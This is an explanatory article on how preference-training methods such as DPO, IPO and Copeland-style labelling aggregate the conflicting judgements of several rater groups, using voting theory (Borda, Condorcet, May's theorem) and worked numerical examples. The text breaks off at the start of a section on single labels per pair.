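# Group preference optimization: training one policy on the conflicting preferences of several stakeholders

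## How preference training works for one rater and for a group

Group preference optimization trains one language model on the judgements of people who disagree about what a good answer is. Chatbot developers commonly collect judgements by showing people two answers to the same question and recording which one each person picks. They then adjust the model to write more answers of the preferred kind. The standard methods treat all the choices as though one person had made them. This does little harm when people mostly agree, but when they differ over politics, religion or how long a summary should be, the training procedure determines how much weight each view gets, usually without anyone having chosen those weights.

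Since 2024, researchers have proposed methods that account for disagreement among stakeholders, the people or groups whose judgements count in training. Most of these methods extend direct preference optimization (DPO), a training technique from 2023. They all train one model to serve several stakeholders, but they differ in the objective they set for it.

### Prompts, responses and comparisons

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the response. It gives every possible response a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get different responses. The rule that assigns these probabilities is called the policy, written π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. Training changes the policy so that some responses become more probable. Others must become less probable, because the probabilities still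 have to add up to one.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, describes the usual procedure. Developers first train the model on good examples of the task, which produces the reference policy, π_ref. They then use this policy to generate two responses to each of many prompts, and human raters choose the response they prefer. Each such judgement is called a comparison and is recorded as the prompt x, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻.

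Comparing responses is easier for raters than writing out what they want from the model or giving marks out of ten. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can specify it formally. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score each response. They then adjust the policy by trial and error towards high-scoring responses.

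### From comparisons to scores

A comparison tells which response a rater preferred and nothing about the strength of the preference. The Bradley–Terry model extracts strengths from the frequencies of many choices. It assumes that each response to a prompt has a score r(x, y), also called its reward, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

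P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The symbol ≻ means "preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95%.

Only the gaps between scores affect choice probabilities. Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level of the scores cannot be recovered from comparisons. The size of a gap depends on both how much a rater cares and how consistently the rater chooses. Writing the score as η · u(y) separates the two. The utility u(y) is the value the rater places on response y, and the choice sharpness η is how reliably the rater picks the response with higher utility. With a utility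 gap of 0.2, the rater picks the better response 55% of the time when η is 1 and 98% of the time when η is 20.

Developers fit the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. To do this, they minimise the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over all comparisons, which decreases as the preferred responses' scores rise relative to those of the rejected ones.

### From scores to the DPO loss

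A policy that always returned the top-scoring response would maximise the score, and it would probably be a bad policy. The reward model has learned from responses of a certain kind and its scores mean little for text unlike them. Developers therefore reward the policy for high-scoring responses and penalise it for moving away from the reference policy. For each prompt they look for the policy π that maximises

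E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E is the average over responses drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the same responses; it is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they part. The penalty strength β sets the price of that distance. (Halpern and colleagues use the letter for the inverse quantity, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

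Rafailov and colleagues derive an exact solution to this problem in four steps. First, they combine the two terms, which are averages over the same responses, into the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). Second, they divide by −β, so maximizing that average becomes minimizing the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β.

Third, since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, next to the reference policy. The product π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) does not add up to one over all responses, so it is not yet a policy. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one:

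π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is then KL( π ‖ π_r ) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the divergence needs to be minimised, and it reaches its minimum, zero, only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the best policy.

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Suppose three responses have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 and are equally likely under the reference policy. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 41%, 34% and 25%. Lowering β to 0.1, the default in the DPO paper's experiments, weakens the penalty and changes these probabilities to 88%, 12% and less than 1%.

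The formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. DPO gets round the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any reward is therefore readable from the policy that is optimal for it, up to a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and in the gap the awkward term cancels:

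P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π_r(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π_r(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

The reward has disappeared from the right-hand side. What remains is a prediction of human choices in terms of two policies, one fixed and one to be found, and developers can fit it to the comparisons as they would have fitted a reward model. That gives the DPO loss, an average over all recorded comparisons:

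L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

β log( π / π_ref ) now serves as the score, which is why the paper's subtitle describes a language model as secretly a reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty still enters implicitly, through the reference policy in the denominators. Each training step makes a preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the step is larger when the policy's implicit scores rank the pair in the wrong order. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

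### Where the single rater comes in

The score r(x, y) depends on a prompt and a response, but not on the person judging. Records in the DPO dataset also omit the rater, containing only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) adds the rater as a fourth entry to model people who differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls the standard practice the "preference homogeneity assumption". Under this assumption, raters are interchangeable, and when two of them disagree, at least one has made a noisy reading of a score that both share.

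In one of the original DPO experiments, the assumption that all preferences come from one rater was true by construction. To test control of sentiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a classifier to score continuations of film reviews and built the preference pairs from those scores, so the classifier was the only rater. The assumption is not true of preferences collected from a population.

Consider 100 people, of whom 55 always prefer response A to response B and 45 always prefer B. If each person compares the two once, the DPO loss receives 55 records that prefer A and 45 that prefer B. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) describes how the loss terms of such conflicting pairs offset each other and leave the policy skewed towards the majority. If these are the only comparisons, the loss is lowest when σ of the score gap equals 0.55, which gives A a lead of 0.2. One undecided person who chose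 A 55 times in 100 would have produced the same data and therefore the same policy. At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, a lead of 0.2 makes A about seven times as probable as B, so a population split 55 to 45 produces a policy that splits 88 to 12 between the two responses.

### Three other things called "group"

Several methods have "group" in their names, but the names are a poor guide to what the methods do. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) has the closest name to the topic of this report but is the least relevant, because it adapts a model to one chosen group at a time. It attaches a separate module to the language model and trains the module on survey answers from several groups, so that it learns to predict a new group's remaining answers from a few examples. These predictions then steer the model towards that group. In tests, the module beat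 the best alternatives by an average of 7.1% on 22 demographic groups in the United States and 8.4% on 14 countries. The method does not combine the preferences of different groups. Someone has to choose which group the model should follow, so the method does not address how to serve two groups at once.

The abbreviation GRPO has two meanings. The more common is group relative policy optimization, where the group is a batch of responses to one prompt. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the policy generates many responses, each response receives a reward, and training subtracts the batch's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Responses with rewards above the mean become more probable. The procedure is the same whether the rewards come from one person's preferences or a thousand people's.

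Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed the other GRPO, group robust preference optimization, for groups of people. Their method, presented in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimises the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

### What a group prefers

Members of a group can want different things from one answer, and there are several ways to define what the group as a whole prefers. All of them start from the preference profile, which lists how each member ranks the responses or, in a richer version, how much utility each member gets from each response. For example, a prompt might have three responses, A, B and C, and the population might consist of three groups, each made up of people who share the same preferences.

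| Group | Share of population | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Suppose also that choice sharpness is high, so that everyone reliably picks the response with the higher utility. The win probability of one response against another is then the share of the population that prefers it. A has a win probability of 55% against B, because only group 1 prefers A to B, and also 55% against C. B has a win probability of 85% against C, because only group 3 prefers C to B.

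A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others in head-to-head votes. Here it is A. (A population need not have one: majorities can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.)

The Borda score of a response is its average win probability against the responses it is compared with. A scores (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55. B loses narrowly to A but beats C easily, so it scores (0.45 + 0.85)/2 = 0.65, the highest of the three. C comes last with 0.30. The two classical ways of counting votes therefore pick different responses to the same prompt. Borda's method picks B, while Condorcet's picks A because it beats both of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the argument over which candidate should win such an election to Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in the 18th century.

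Neither count measures how much anyone gains or loses. Group 2 prefers B to A by 0.9 and group 1 prefers A to B by only 0.2, yet each member of either group has one vote in a comparison. A social welfare function uses these amounts by combining the utilities of all stakeholders into one number to be maximised. Three such functions recur in the literature.

- The average takes each group's utility in proportion to its size. B reaches 0.77, against 0.595 for A and 0.575 for C.
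- The worst-off rule looks only at the group with the lowest utility. Under A that group gets 0.1 and under B 0.2. Under C nobody gets less than 0.5, so C is the best single response by this rule.
- The Nash product multiplies the utilities together, so that a very low utility for anyone drags the whole figure down, though less ruthlessly than under the worst-off rule. If every person counts once (each group's utility raised to the power of its share), B wins with 0.69, ahead of C with 0.55 and A with 0.35. If every group counts once whatever its size, the products are 0.25 for C, 0.16 for B and 0.01 for A.

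The reversal in the Nash product comes from nothing but the choice of who counts as a stakeholder, the person or the group.

The same profile also shows why one shared score cannot describe this population. To match the votes between A and B and between B and C, A must lead B by about 0.2 and B must lead C by about 1.7. A would then lead C by about 1.9 and win 87% of their contests, but it wins 55%. No other set of scores can match all three pairs, because each win probability fixes the gap between two scores and the three gaps do not add up. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of different Bradley–Terry raters is not in general a Bradley–Terry rater.

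The DPO derivation fails for a group at one step. Suppose the aim is to maximise the average reward of all members, minus the usual penalty. The closed-form solution still holds with the average reward in place of r, and so does the link between the policy and the average reward gap. The next step fails because it needs σ of the average gap, whereas comparisons show how often people choose one response, which is the average of σ over each person's own gap. The two are equal for a single rater but can differ for a group. In the example, the average utility gap between A and B is −0.175, in B's favour, but 55% of the recorded choices favour A, so a method that treats the votes as a measure of average utility wrongly ranks A above B.

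Most people would choose A over either alternative, but it leaves 45% of them with a utility of 0.1. B is the first choice of only 30%, but it has the best Borda score and the highest average utility. C does the most for the group that fares worst. Because a policy is a set of probabilities, it could also return A, B and C 55%, 30% and 15% of the time, so that each group's favourite appears in proportion to the group's size. The dispute is over which of these the policy should aim for.

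## The case for pooling everyone's comparisons

By default, developers put all stakeholders' comparisons into one dataset and run ordinary DPO on it. This procedure settles disagreements by a rule, even though it looks neutral. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting rules inside machine learning, observes that preference-learning losses implement particular voting rules, most notably Borda's, even when their designers intend to be neutral. The link to Borda has been proved for pooled comparisons. The best argument for pooling follows from this result, as do several of the complaints against it.

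### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

The theorem makes two idealised assumptions. The first is that comparisons are unlimited, so the data give the true win probability P(y ≻ z) for every pair of responses. The second is that training can raise or lower each response's score without changing any other. If all pairs are equally common, the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues prove a more general version, and the argument has three steps.

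First, take one pair, y and z, and write d for the gap r(y) − r(z). The pair contributes this much to the loss:

−P(y ≻ z) · log σ(d) − (1 − P(y ≻ z)) · log σ(−d)

The slope of this expression in d is σ(d) − P(y ≻ z), the predicted win probability minus the true one.

Second, at the minimum no change to the score of y can lower the loss, so the slopes from all the pairs containing y must add up to zero. That gives

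Σ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ P(y ≻ z), summing over all responses z other than y

The right-hand side is y's Borda score multiplied by its number of opponents. The fit therefore matches every response's average win probability, even if it gets the probabilities for individual pairs wrong.

The third step adds ½ to both sides, which counts a comparison of y with itself as a tie. The left-hand side is now F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. F is the same function for every response and increases with t, so a higher Borda score goes with a higher fitted score.

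Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results, and credit *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) with restating the theorem for RLHF. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores because, without one, the loss may have no minimum at finite scores when a response wins every comparison. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) derive the corresponding equation for the loss with this penalty, and responses are still ranked by average win probability.

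DPO uses β log( π / π_ref ) in its loss instead of fitting separate scores. A policy that can assign any probabilities can produce any differences between these quantities, so the loss has the same minimum as it does with separate scores. At that minimum, training has multiplied the probability of the response with the highest Borda score by the largest factor.

### Pooled DPO on responses A, B and C

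With A's score set at 0 and all three pairs equally common, the fitted scores for the three-group population are about 0.28 for B and −0.71 for C.

| Pair | Share preferring the first | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 43% |
| A against C | 55% | 67% |
| B against C | 85% | 73% |

Every prediction is off by 12 percentage points. The errors cancel for each response, as the theorem requires. For example, A's predicted share is 12 points too low against B and 12 points too high against C. But because of the first error, the fitted scores predict that most people prefer B to A, when most actually prefer A to B.

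If the reference policy writes all three responses equally often, training with β = 1 gives A 35%, B 47% and C 17%. With β = 0.1, B gets 94% and A less than 6%. Dividing the scores by β turns the gap of 0.28 between B and A into 2.8, so B goes from 1.3 times as probable as A to about 17 times. A weak penalty therefore turns a mild group preference into near-certainty, although 55% of the group here does not share that preference. Halpern and colleagues warn that a weak penalty magnifies aggregation errors that look minor in the scores.

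The theorem is about a response's probability relative to the reference policy, so a response can have the best Borda score and still be rare. Suppose the reference policy writes A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, with the same fitted scores as before. Training at β = 1 changes these to 68%, 15% and 17%. B's share grows by half, the largest proportional increase of the three, but B is still the least common response.

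### What speaks for it

B is easy to defend because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of the population ranks A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of Borda, which favours widely accepted responses, picks compromises that no subgroup strongly objects to, and marks down polarising responses. B also has the highest average utility in this population, but comparisons alone cannot guarantee that, and in bad cases pooling picks a response with much lower average utility than the best one.

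Pooling is also undemanding. Developers don't have to ask raters about their religion or politics, decide which divisions matter, or estimate how large each group is. They need one dataset, one loss and one policy. (Pooling counts comparisons, though, and not people. A rater who judges 500 pairs has 500 times the influence of one who judges a single pair.)

With free scores, pooling also preserves unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to that response. So y does at least as well as z against every other response and beats z head to head, which gives y the higher Borda score.

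Halpern and colleagues report an old complaint that Borda favours bland candidates over distinctive ones with strong supporters and strong opponents. How much this matters depends on the prompt. Many people would want a compromise on a question about abortion, but fewer would want one when they ask for a poem. Another problem is that Borda takes account of ranks but not utilities. Group 3 ranks B second but gets a utility of only 0.2 from it, and its comparisons show that it prefers B to A but not that it dislikes both.

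*Distributional Preference Learning* treats such cases as "hidden context", information that shaped the raters' judgements but never reached the model. It keeps the pooled data but replaces each response's single score with a distribution of utilities. The distribution can help reveal that hidden context is present, and developers can use it to train the policy to avoid responses that risk very low utility.

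### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose the model words answer A in six slightly different ways, so there are eight responses instead of three. Raters don't care which wording they get, and all pairs are again equally common. Each version of A now has a Borda score of 0.514 and B has 0.507, so A has overtaken B even though no rater's preferences have changed. This happens because each new wording of A adds a comparison that B narrowly loses and the other versions of A tie.

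Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, which recur in different words, in a different order or at greater length. Developers can delete exact copies before training, but these near-duplicates are harder to catch.

To address this worry, Procaccia and colleagues require that when a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two get nearly the same score and adding the new one barely changes any other score. They prove that standard fitting doesn't meet this requirement, and they propose a weighted loss that does. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of its two responses.

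Their illustration places three responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and cuts the original's to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. The new fit ranks responses by a weighted average of their win probabilities. If the six versions of A share one third of the total weight, B ranks first again.

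The team also ran a small experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard fitting gave descriptions about romance the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art scored highest. The weighted loss gave each topic roughly the same score with and without the near-duplicates.

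The experiment shows that the problem can occur, using one prompt and simulated raters. Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common it is in real data. Their theory also assumes that every pair of responses is compared many times. A freshly generated response usually appears in only one comparison, so they suggest grouping similar responses first.

A larger reservation is that the weights depend on how developers turn text into points and measure the distance between them. Halpern and colleagues therefore conclude that developers no longer have to find duplicates but must instead specify when two responses count as close. The guarantee also assumes that raters value nearby responses almost equally. A measure that puts "this is safe" next to "this is not safe" would break that assumption.

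### How a fitted score can overrule everyone

In the Borda theorem, every response has its own score. A usable score function must also rate responses that nobody has compared, so it computes all scores from features of the text with one shared set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that pooling loses its most basic guarantee under this restriction. The paper studied scores that are linear in the features, such as r = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with two features. In practice, the features would be the numbers a language model uses to represent a text, and the weights θ would form a final layer trained on top.

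Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the counterexample of Ge and colleagues in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. It starts with three responses that have two features each, D = (2, 1), E = (1, 1) and F = (0, 0). A majority, say 60%, values the sum of the two features and ranks the responses D, E, F. The other 40% wants as little as possible of the first feature, ignores the second, and ranks the responses F, E, D.

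All three pairs split 60 to 40, so the best fit spaces the scores evenly, with D as far above E as E is above F. D and E differ by 1 in the first feature only, while E and F differ by 1 in both, so the spacing is even only if θ₂ is zero. The fitted score therefore does not depend on the second feature, although most people value it.

The construction then adds a near-copy of F with features (−0.01, 0.02). The majority prefers the copy because its sum is higher, and the minority prefers it because it has less of the first feature. But the fitted score depends only on the first feature and increases with it, so training rewards F over the copy that everyone prefers. To preserve the rest of the fit, the construction also adds near-copies of D and E, so that each original comparison recurs four times.

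Minimizing the loss does not correct the mistake because the mistake barely raises the loss. F and its copy are so close that their scores barely differ under any moderate weights, and a change in θ₂ large enough to reverse them would disturb the spacing of the other responses, raising the loss by more than the correction would lower it. Scaling up all the weights would not help, because some raters are on the losing side of every disputed pair, so large score gaps raise the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the effect to a limited budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features.

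A linear score can express the majority's ranking, but the fit does not return it. With θ = (1, 1), the majority's own weights, the score would agree with the majority on all pairs, including the unanimous one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same observation about this construction. The failure extends to a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

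Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible scores can still fail. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with a single hidden layer of any fixed width from two units up, when their parameters are suitably bounded. In the polynomial case, two thirds of the raters want more of the first feature and one third want more of the second. The raters agree on one pair, in which one response has more of both features. In every other pair, the response with more of the first feature has less of the second. The best-fitting polynomial is close to −x₁ − x₂, which falls as either feature rises, so in the unanimous pair it prefers the response with less of both.

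These counterexamples use more responses as the score function becomes more flexible, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. For a given set of responses, a flexible enough function can score each one independently, so the Borda theorem applies and unanimity is safe. This is true even of a linear function with two features when there are three responses that don't lie on one line. None of the theorems covers a large language model whose layers all change in training, or gives an estimate of how often the failure occurs.

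Thousands of raters rarely agree completely. Halpern and colleagues care about unanimity because every standard voting rule satisfies it. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, since one response can easily be better than another on all of them.

Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy for linear scores is to design the dataset so that the feature differences between compared responses have equal length and point equally often in all directions. Under further assumptions, a linear score trained on such data respects unanimity, though it can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also keeps the score linear but changes the training algorithm. On synthetic and real preference data, the resulting linear score violated unanimity and majority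 rankings less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model did.

### Which pairs the raters see

A Borda score is an average over opponents, so it depends on how often each opponent appears. Suppose developers draw both responses in each pair from the same model. A does 5 points better than B against either A or B (counting a response against itself as a draw), but 30 points worse than B against C. B therefore has the higher Borda score only if C makes up more than one seventh of the responses. If the model writes C 10% of the time, pooled DPO favours A.

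The choice between A and B therefore depends on how often the model writes C, which only 15% of people like best. The six wordings of A affected the result in the same way, by reducing C to one response in eight. Developers usually draw the pairs from the reference policy, so that policy influences the result through both the penalty and the comparisons. Developers can control the sampling or reweight the data afterwards, as the weighted loss does, but they still have to decide which mix of opponents is right.

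Uneven coverage of pairs does more damage, because the Borda theorem no longer holds. If raters never compare A with C, the scores can match the two remaining pairs perfectly, and A ranks first. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, the trained policy then gives A a probability of 88%, whereas it gave B 94% when the data included all three pairs.

The number of labels per pair also affects which response pooled fitting ranks first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, because a second would double the cost. If every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, each recorded win probability is 0 or 1. A response that won all its comparisons then has a Borda score of 1, higher than any other response's, so pooled fitting ranks it first. Xiao and colleagues conclude that under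 this practice standard reward fitting finds the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, and they offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite its theoretical defects.

The winner it finds is the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels, which may differ from the population's. Suppose a different random person labels each of the three pairs among A, B and C. A, the population's Condorcet winner, has a 30% chance of winning both its comparisons, compared with 38% for B and 7% for C. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the three scores are equal. To find A reliably, developers need to collect many labels for each pair and keep only the majority result. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins.

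## The case for the Condorcet winner

Pooled training favours B in the three-group population, although 55% of people prefer A to B. A long tradition in voting theory counts this as a mistake. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), the Marquis de Condorcet argued that a voting rule should elect the candidate who wins every head-to-head contest, if there is one. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to language models and says that if every prompt has a Condorcet winner, the optimal policy answers each prompt with its winner. For the three groups, that policy always returns A.

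### From two responses to many

The argument starts from the case where nobody disputes what a majority is. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with only two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a verdict (possibly a tie) and also meets these conditions:

- Anonymity: exchanging the votes of two people does not change the verdict.
- Neutrality: if everyone swaps their preference between the options, the verdict swaps too.
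- Positive responsiveness: if A is tied or ahead and one more person shifts towards A, A wins.

The proof is short. Suppose 45 people prefer A, 45 prefer B and 10 are indifferent. If everyone with a preference reverses it, the totals stay the same, so anonymity requires the same result, but neutrality requires the result to reverse. The result must therefore be a tie. If the 10 indifferent people then switch to A one at a time, positive responsiveness makes A the winner after the first switch and keeps it the winner after the other nine. A must therefore win a vote of 55 to 45, and the same reasoning works for any totals.

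Condorcet's proposal applies this two-way vote to every pair of responses, which makes the winner, A, stable, because no majority would vote to replace it with another response. If the policy answered with B, 55% of people would vote to replace it with A, and if it answered with C, 85% would vote to replace it with B.

The votes also don't require comparing utilities between people. Suppose group 1 had stated its utilities on a scale three times as large, so that A was worth 3.0 to its members, B 2.4 and C 1.5. A would then have a higher average utility than B, 1.695 against 1.65, although nobody's ranking had changed. Anyone who maximises average utility therefore has to decide which scale is right, whereas the Condorcet winner is A on either scale.

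The number of other responses does not matter either. The six wordings of A changed the Borda result, but each one still beats B and C and ties with the other five. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) uses the term weak Condorcet winner for an alternative that wins or ties every pairing.

Stakeholders also gain less from misreporting under the Condorcet rule than under Borda. Suppose 55 of 100 people are in group 1, and 30 of those 55 falsely report that they prefer C to B. B's Borda score falls from 0.65 to 0.50, C's rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and A wins with an unchanged 0.55, which is the outcome group 1 wanted. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* proves that no single voter can gain this way under the Condorcet rule if a Condorcet winner exists both before and after the false report. A voter who prefers some response b to the winner a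 is not part of the majority that prefers a to b, so no false report from this voter can break up that majority and make b the winner. Under further conditions, no other rule on such profiles has this property. The guarantee does not cover a false report that creates a cycle and leaves no winner.

A policy trained with a penalty for diverging from the reference policy meets this ideal only approximately. The penalty favours responses that the reference policy already makes likely, which breaks May's neutrality. Xiao and colleagues point out that the top-scoring response stays the most probable only if the penalty's weight, β, is small enough.

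### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

An and Du suggest viewing DPO as a tournament in which each comparison is an arrow from one response to another. In pooled data, arrows run in both directions between two responses when people disagree about them. The most direct way to make DPO favor the Condorcet winner is to keep only the direction with more arrows. Developers have several people judge each pair, record the response that most of them prefer, and discard the count, so votes of 55 to 45 and 95 to 5 produce the same record.

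Xiao and colleagues call the reward-model version of this method Copeland RLHF. It minimises

−Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), summing over all pairs of responses

where y⁺ is now the response that most raters of the pair prefer. Putting β log( π / π_ref ) in place of r gives the DPO version.

The slope argument behind the Borda theorem also applies here, with one change. Majority labels turn every win probability into 0 or 1, so the sum of a response's win probabilities is the number of majority contests it wins. Copeland's rule ranks responses by that number. Among n responses, the Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins, and every other response has at most n − 2 because it loses to the Condorcet winner. In the running example, A has two wins, B has one and C has none.

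Xiao and colleagues prove that Copeland's rule has four properties when raters have complete, consistent rankings. It ranks y above z if everyone prefers y to z. It ranks a response first if more than half the raters do, and it ranks a Condorcet winner first. If the majorities form a consistent order from best to worst, it reproduces that order. Their paper is theoretical, and they say its main limitation is the need for many more raters and labels.

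The number of extra raters needed depends on how close the contests are. With five raters per pair, the majority label for B against C, an 85 to 15 split, is right 97% of the time. For A against B, a 55 to 45 split, it is right only 59% of the time, and developers would need about 270 raters to reach 95%. Discarding the count also loses the most information in close contests, since the record no longer shows that the vote was close.

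### Why the penalty loses its hold

With majority labels, the training loss has no minimum at finite scores. A wins both its contests, so a perfect fit must predict that it wins each with probability 1, which no finite score gap can do. The loss therefore keeps falling as A's score rises. Majority labels discard the votes of the 45% who prefer B, which keep the gap between A and B finite in pooled data.

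This also leaves a gap in the proof of the Copeland ranking. Xiao and colleagues set the slopes of the loss to zero, which assumes a finite minimum, but there is none when a Condorcet winner exists. A small penalty on large scores repairs the proof if all pairs are equally common, because the minimum becomes finite and the scores follow the number of wins.

For DPO the side effect is more serious, because β is meant to keep the policy near the reference policy. At the optimum, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, relative to the reference policy, is the score gap divided by β. If the gap has no limit, no value of β limits the ratio. In practice the gap stops growing when training stops, so the stopping point matters at least as much as β. A gap of 5 already brings the loss for a pair below 0.01, and it makes A about 150 times as probable as B when β is 1 and the reference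 policy gives them equal probability.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar, Guo and colleagues introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

E[ ( log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) − 1/(2β) )² ]

The two logarithms measure how much training has raised or lowered each response's probability relative to the reference policy. IPO's loss is smallest when the difference between them is exactly 1/(2β), and it rises if the difference grows larger. For a single pair with win probability P, the best difference is (P − ½)/β. When the label is unanimous (P = 1), this equals 1/(2β), whereas the best difference under DPO would be infinite.

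*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that IPO's optimal policy has an explicit formula, while DPO's generally has to be found by solving an equation. If developers draw both responses in each pair independently from one model, IPO's optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(s(y)/β). Here s(y) is y's average probability of beating a response drawn from that model, counting a response against itself as ½. If the model produces the three responses equally often and each pair is labeled with the majority's preference, s is 5/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C.

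Here are the resulting policies for β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes all three equally often.

| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pooled votes | 6% | 94% | under 1% |
| IPO on pooled votes | 32% | 62% | 6% |
| DPO on majority labels, in the limit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| IPO on majority labels | 96% | 3% | under 1% |

The change from B to A comes from the labels, not the squared loss, because IPO on pooled votes still ranks responses by their Borda scores. The squared loss does restore the influence of β. With majority labels and β = 1, IPO gives A only 45%.

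The formula also shows that with majority labels, the mix of opponents no longer decides between A and B, which was one complaint against pooling. If the sampling model writes the Condorcet winner with probability a, the winner's s is 1 − a/2, since it beats every other response and ties with itself. Every other response loses to the winner and so has an s below 1 − a. IPO on majority labels therefore raises the Condorcet winner's probability by the largest factor under any mix of opponents, though its lead shrinks when the winner and its closest rival are both rare in the sampling model's outputs.

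### One label for each pair

Ordinary training can unintentionally have the same target, because single labels, like majority labels, make every recorded win probability 0 or 1. Xiao and colleagues therefore derive their theorem about single labels as a special case of the theorem for Copeland RLHF, and they call the result "largely incidental".

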